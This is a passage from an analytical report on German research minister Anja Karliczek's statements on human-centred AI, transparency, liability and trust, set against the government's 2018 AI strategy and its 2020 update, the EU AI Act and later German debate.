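Karliczek said that the campaign "makes technology transparent and so creates trust and competence". The claim about competence is plausible, but the published forsa results do not include a question about trust, so they do not test whether transparency creates it. People who learn more about a technology sometimes trust it less, occasionally with good reason.

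### The doctor in the digital strategy

Karliczek came closest to a worked example of human-centred AI in her signed foreword to *Digitale Zukunft*. She wrote that the strategy aimed to shape digitalisation so that it serves people, and she imagined three scenes from the future. In the medical scene, a doctor takes time for her patients. She enters examination results into a computer, which compares them with other cases and draws conclusions. She uses AI to find a therapy tailored to the individual patient, then discusses it with the patient, and they decide together.

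In Karliczek's scene, AI does much of the work but reaches the patient only through the doctor. The doctor decides to use it and brings its suggestion into the conversation, and nothing happens until the patient has had a say. Karliczek did not write that the doctor remains responsible, but the scene makes little sense otherwise. It also gives "serving people" a concrete meaning that her slogans lack: better treatment, more time, and a person who answers for the result. Civey's respondents had judged much the same arrangement, a doctor supported by AI rather than AI alone.

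The scene leaves out what could go wrong. The doctor might disagree with the computer or be too busy to check it, and the therapy might harm the patient. The example also depends on explainable AI, which Karliczek did not mention, because a doctor can discuss a recommendation properly only if she knows roughly why the system made it. These were practical questions, since the ministry was funding attempts at this kind of medicine in PANTHER.

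In another of her scenes, an elderly woman in the country orders a self-driving car by smartphone, takes it to the station, travels to the city by train and flies to her grandson's door in an air taxi. AI serves her by getting her where she wants to go, but with no professional overseeing the car's software, she has to trust the manufacturer and whoever approved the vehicle. Karliczek presented both scenes as examples of technology that improves lives. But the passenger, unlike the doctor, doesn't control the AI, and a policy for her needs much more law and testing.

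She did mention safeguards in the foreword. She asked how "we protect our own data and our privacy", and answered that the government was using its AI strategy to strengthen data security and privacy, and was funding AI applications that protect consumers. The ministry's officials went further in the unsigned chapters, writing that trust grows when people can experience in practice that digitalisation rests on shared values and serves them. They also named good lawmaking, reliable security, open communication and general understanding as sources of trust. They set a target, which Karliczek had not announced in her own statements, that all the ministry's funding guidelines on digitalisation would in future take ethical and social questions into account. It is possible to check whether the guidelines do this, though "take into account" requires little.

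### Few words of her own on transparency and liability

Karliczek said very little about how people should be able to understand individual AI decisions, and nothing about who is liable for damage AI systems cause. She raised neither subject in her February speech, her Science Year statements or the foreword. Her one direct use of the word "transparent" was about the board game.

The 2018 AI strategy used "transparency" in a different sense, to mean that people could see how a system had reached a decision and challenge it. If a bank's software turns down a customer for a loan, she needs to know which of her details counted against her, and having played "Mensch, Maschine!" is little help with that. The game may even give a slightly false impression, because anyone at the table can look at the remaining moves and see why its machine plays as it does, while modern machine learning systems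 are seldom so easy to understand.

That summer the AfD asked the government why its AI strategy had left out responsibility and damages. Karliczek's ministry replied on 26 July on behalf of the whole government, so the reply is a joint text rather than her own statement. The Bundesregierung's *Künstliche Intelligenz und deren Verantwortung* (2019) said that liability was already being broadly debated in Germany and abroad, that the government was taking part, and that the strategy provided for a review of gaps in the law. For concrete proposals it pointed to the Data Ethics Commission, which was due to report in October.

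The European Parliament had suggested that the most advanced autonomous robots might one day count as "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. The German government had no plans at the time to create such a status. This fits Karliczek's example of the doctor, because making a robot liable would let the people behind it escape responsibility. But the government did not say how a court should divide the blame between a developer, a hospital and a doctor.

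The AfD also asked how the government was meeting the growing need for responsible use of AI. The government replied that a broad public dialogue should make everyone from developers to users aware of the ethical and legal limits, and that the Science Year was making an important contribution. It also mentioned its planned AI observatory and the work of the Data Ethics Commission. Public events can make developers and users think, but it is odd that an answer about responsibility included a ship and a board game when nobody had yet settled the legal side.

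### A different view inside the ministry

Ina Schieferdecker, a computer scientist who headed the ministry's department for digitalisation and innovation research, said more about transparency. Deutsche Welle interviewed her on 5 December at the AI Camp. The ministry and the German Informatics Society ran the camp, a one-day meeting for 150 young AI researchers, according to Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *1. Convention für wissenschaftlichen Nachwuchs in der KI-Forschung* (2019). Deutsche Welle printed the interview as altered by the ministry, and none of it records Karliczek's opinions.

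Abbany, the interviewer, mentioned that AI is often described as a black box. Schieferdecker replied that she often heard people on panels call for transparent algorithms. Her degree enabled her to understand and develop algorithms, but she did not believe everyone had to understand AI. "Not everyone can understand it", she said. She added that most people do not know how planes fly or how giant tankers float either, and that they would have to learn to trust digital technology too.

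Karliczek said that, in return for the public's trust, developers had to consider people's safety concerns and basic principles from the start. Because every technical system has limits, she said, there also had to be processes and tools for cases that go wrong, so that people could understand an AI's decision and counter it if it affected them.

This view relies much more on safeguards than Karliczek's public statements did. If most people will never understand AI, lessons and exhibitions are not enough to earn public trust. The two views are compatible, since pupils can learn the principle of machine learning and rejected applicants can still have a right to an explanation they can follow. Schieferdecker also wanted public debate about every aspect of AI, including people's fears, without disregarding emotional responses.

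Schieferdecker's comparison with aircraft is stronger than she made it sound in the interview. Passengers who know nothing about aerodynamics have reason to board a plane because authorities certify the aircraft, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and airlines are liable to the victims. Schieferdecker spoke of developers' duties and of tools, but named no authority that would enforce the duties or give anyone a right to the tools. She said Europe's data protection rules had made a difference. When Abbany asked when there would be tangible decisions and enforceable laws on AI, she said that guidelines already existed and the process was ongoing. She did not expect any single decision to change everything overnight.

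## What did she stress in 2020 and 2021, and what came of it?

Karliczek spoke to the Bundestag about the AI strategy again on 16 April 2021, this time about the update the cabinet had adopted in December 2020. She talked mostly about prosperity, whereas in 2019 she had made values one of the strategy's four pillars.

### The speech of April 2021

Karliczek began her speech with the pandemic. She told the opposition that there was no reason to paint everything black (all her words from this speech are translated), and cited the coronavirus vaccine from Mainz as proof that long-term research funding pays off. She said Germany was now deciding "not only how we want to live in future, but also on what".

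Her answer was three key technologies: microelectronics, quantum computers and AI. She discussed AI last, in only four sentences, saying that Germany had funded AI research since the 1980s and wanted to be the most attractive place in the world for it, and that the government would spend five billion euros on AI by 2025. She said more about extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers use to make the most powerful chips and which a representative of the optics company Zeiss had explained to her that week.

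In June 2020, as part of its economic recovery package, the coalition added two billion euros to the original three billion from 2018 (German Federal Government, 2020). At the time of the 2020 update, the ministries were still deciding how to divide the extra money, but they wanted to spend it mainly on supercomputers, data, research centres and links with regional business.

When Diether Dehm of the Left Party intervened during the speech, Karliczek replied that Germany had to aim to be number one in these technologies because "number two no longer earns money". Her reply amounts to an answer to René Röspel of the SPD, who had asked in 2019 whether Germany needed to lead the world market at all.

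Her claim is too strong as a description of markets, and her own best example counts against it. She told the house that only the Dutch company ASML, with its German partners Zeiss and Trumpf, could build the machines for ultraviolet chipmaking. ASML shows that one company can take a whole market, but the German firms make their money there as partners of a leader in another country. German companies also earned substantial revenue from products and services that used AI, although Germany did not lead the world in it. According to a study that the ministries cited in the update, this revenue was almost 60 billion euros in 2019, even though only about six per cent of the companies surveyed used AI at all. The figure measures sales, not profits, and AI may have contributed little to some of the products.

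She raised values twice, once when she imagined getting into her car, telling it where to go and letting it drive. She said that "we want to be able to entrust our lives" to the technology in such cars. In 2019 she had mostly treated trust as a result of information and discussion. Here she expected the technology to be trustworthy, which is a better starting point, though she again left out testing and liability.

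The other place was near the end, where she said it was still open which region of the world would set the tone in new technologies, and who would set "technological and value-based standards" and so be able to enforce them. She wanted to settle many of these standards together with "the free democratic world". In the 2019 speech she had already asked democracies to anchor their values jointly, but there she had also named the values and the two rivals, China and the United States. This time she did not name either country or mention ethics, human dignity or the Christian view of the human being.

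### A new view or a different occasion?

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2021) records that the sitting opened with a bill for a nationwide "emergency brake" on infections, and that Merkel told members the situation was very serious. The house later debated the AI update together with a government programme on microelectronics, so Karliczek had to talk about chips, but she chose to bring up quantum computers.

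She also had a record to defend, which gave her good reason to talk about money and results. In *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), one of the motions on the agenda, the liberal FDP-Fraktion complained that the strategy's projects were still uncoordinated and produced no synergies. The industry association Bitkom (2020) had made a similar criticism in December, finding that the update lacked clear priorities and targets for measuring its success.

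But the agenda also included an AfD motion against any statutory regulation of AI in recruitment, a field in which the government had promised in 2018 to clarify the rights of works councils. Karliczek could have raised ethics here by defending safeguards for job applicants, but she did not.

Her statements from 2020 suggest that she was still interested in the subject. In January 2020 she welcomed BIFOLD, a new AI institute in Berlin due to receive over 32 million euros in federal funding between 2019 and 2022. In a joint press release, TU Berlin's *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* (2020), she said that the institute would also focus on the transparency and explainability of AI systems and on ethical aspects. She added that this "distinguishes us" (translated) from AI research centres on other continents.

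This comparison is more specific than anything in her 2019 speech about how Germany differed from its rivals, and it uses "transparency" as the 2018 AI strategy did. But she offered no evidence for it, and researchers on other continents were also working on explainable AI. A difference in research topics would also do little for the public unless companies had to use the results.

Later in 2020, during the pandemic, she wrote a foreword for *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2020), a progress report from Plattform Lernende Systeme, the expert forum she co-chaired. She began with what AI could do against COVID-19, such as speeding up diagnosis and the search for drugs. She then repeated her earlier position that AI research had to put the human being at the centre and "reach people and serve them" (translated). She wanted the forum to discuss ethics, law and sustainability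 as much as technical innovations.

Her emphasis seems to have changed in one respect. On 3 November 2020 she opened a European conference on data and AI. *Sovereignty and cooperation* (2020), a report by acatech, the German academy of engineering, paraphrases her as saying that anyone who wanted to set standards had to be a technology leader. By its account, she also said that Europe had to claim sovereignty, above all over the exchange of data, and that Gaia-X, a planned European data infrastructure, could be an "anchor of trust" for society, science and industry.

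She had already linked leadership to standards at that conference, where no opposition party was attacking her, so she did not improvise the link in April. In 2019 she had demanded that technology conform to a view of the human being, no matter who was ahead in the race. By late 2020 she was arguing, as Merkel had two years before, that a country must be ahead for its values to count. The two positions are compatible, but in practice the second puts research money before values, and her April speech followed the same order.

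Kristian Kersting, who leads research on machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made a serious argument for the second position a month before her speech, at a press briefing that the Science Media Center Germany published as a transcript. He said that if Germany had enough computing power, its researchers could build and control very large models of their own and "implant our values" in them (translated). He was worried that parts of the government had not understood this. He said that when researchers asked for such infrastructure, some ministries, which he did not name, replied that nobody needed models like GPT-3, a 2020 language model from the American company OpenAI, because Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could already do that.

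At the same briefing, Antonio Krüger, head of the DFKI, praised German funding but said that "the European perspective is clearly missing". CLAIRE and ELLIS, the research networks the Greens had accused Karliczek of neglecting in 2019, still had no official funding, and he called the results of cooperation with France very meagre. Krüger's institute depended on government money, which if anything makes his criticism more credible. It also raises the question of how she could set standards with the whole democratic world, as she wished, when the government was struggling to organise joint research with its closest partner.

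### Ethics in the 2020 update

Karliczek's speech gave little idea of how much the ministries had written about ethics in the update under debate. In it, the German Federal Government promised to put the benefits for people, the common good, the environment and the climate first. It wanted responsible AI to become a trademark of "AI made in Europe", now the main label. It called for effective protection against discrimination and manipulation, and suggested that more diverse development teams would make bias less likely. It also considered letting individuals opt out of public authorities' use of AI in some cases.

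The chapter on regulation was also slightly firmer than the 2018 text. The ministries now wrote that the legal framework "must include" a level of transparency and traceability that matched the risks and, "if necessary", a control structure. They also said that regulation should encourage innovation where the potential was large. As in 2018, they treated a separate law on employees' data as something to examine.

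Some promises had led to results. The standards institute DIN had presented its roadmap, which covered ethical issues, and the labour ministry's AI observatory was working on indicators for the use of AI in work and society. In 2018 the government had called "ethics by design" the hallmark of European AI, but the main text of the update mentions it only once, next to "sustainability by design", in a passage about a planned brand for AI that saves energy and resources.

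On public trust, the ministries largely followed Karliczek's 2019 approach. They wanted every citizen to be well informed in order to "do away with prejudices and demystify AI", and supported a free online course for people with no prior knowledge. They also said that trust in AI was growing, citing a survey in which the share of Germans who could imagine communicating with AI rose from 58 per cent in 2018 to 83 per cent in 2019. But people can imagine communicating with AI without trusting it.

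### The law from Brussels

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, with options for promoting the technology and dealing with its risks. The German government replied in a joint statement that the paper covered essential means of doing both. In the update, the ministries also supported common EU principles for trustworthy AI and welcomed the Commission's plan to check first whether existing law was sufficient. The two governing parties responded separately in September with a motion, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020). They wanted a path for AI based on European values and guided by the aim of improving people's lives.

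Germany held the presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2020, and Karliczek chaired the meetings of the EU's education and research ministers, according to the BMBF. She used the position to speak up for the freedom of research. When ministers met in October to sign a declaration on it, she said that the presidency was dedicated to a "resilient, sovereign and sustainable Europe", as ENRIO's *Bonn Declaration* records. She was not talking about AI, and she does not seem to have taken a prominent position on the White Paper, although she was well placed to do so.

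On 21 April 2021, five days after her speech, the Commission proposed the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, forbids a few uses and puts strict duties on others. The Commission hoped the law would create trust in AI and a functioning single market, according to the Bundesregierung's *Geplante EU-Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für die Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the answer to a later parliamentary question from the AfD. The act was much closer to a "value-based standard" than anything Karliczek had described, but she had not mentioned the coming law in the Bundestag, and she does not seem to have reacted prominently to the proposal.

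The proposal also gives reason to doubt her claim that only technology leaders can set standards. Europe did not lead in AI, but the Commission could still draft binding rules for every company that wanted to sell in its market, as the EU had done with data protection. Leadership probably matters more for what developers build elsewhere and for voluntary technical standards.

### After Karliczek

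Karliczek left the ministry in December 2021. She remained a member of the Bundestag and later became president of the KDFB, a Catholic women's association.

Her successor as research minister was Bettina Stark-Watzinger of the FDP, whose party had complained in 2019 that the coalition talked too much about ethics. Stark-Watzinger nevertheless sounded rather like Karliczek, and she too wanted Europe to lead in AI. At a workshop in Brussels in January 2024, she asked Europeans to build the best and safest AI, so that "AI made in Europe" would stand for "innovative, safe and trustworthy" (translated). Unlike Karliczek, she could point to a law. In the FDP's report *EU in die KI-Spitzenposition bringen* (2024), she called the AI Act an important success for transparency, safety and reliability, but added that Europe's vision for AI must not consist only of rulebooks.

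The act became law later that year, and its obligations take effect in stages. By then the debate in Germany was moving towards simpler rules. In September 2025 Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister and a member of Karliczek's party, complained in an interview for heise online's *Federal Digital Minister* that Europe overburdened young companies with regulations before they had built a product. He called privacy and personal rights "sacrosanct" and said that simplification would not touch fundamental rights. He also wanted to stand up for European values, but did not want this seen as setting himself apart from the United States.

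The Bundestag was still divided over the balance a year later. It debated AI regulation on 25 September 2026 at the Greens' request. The Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) summed up the dispute as whether developers in Germany have enough freedom and what has become of the state's promise to protect its citizens.
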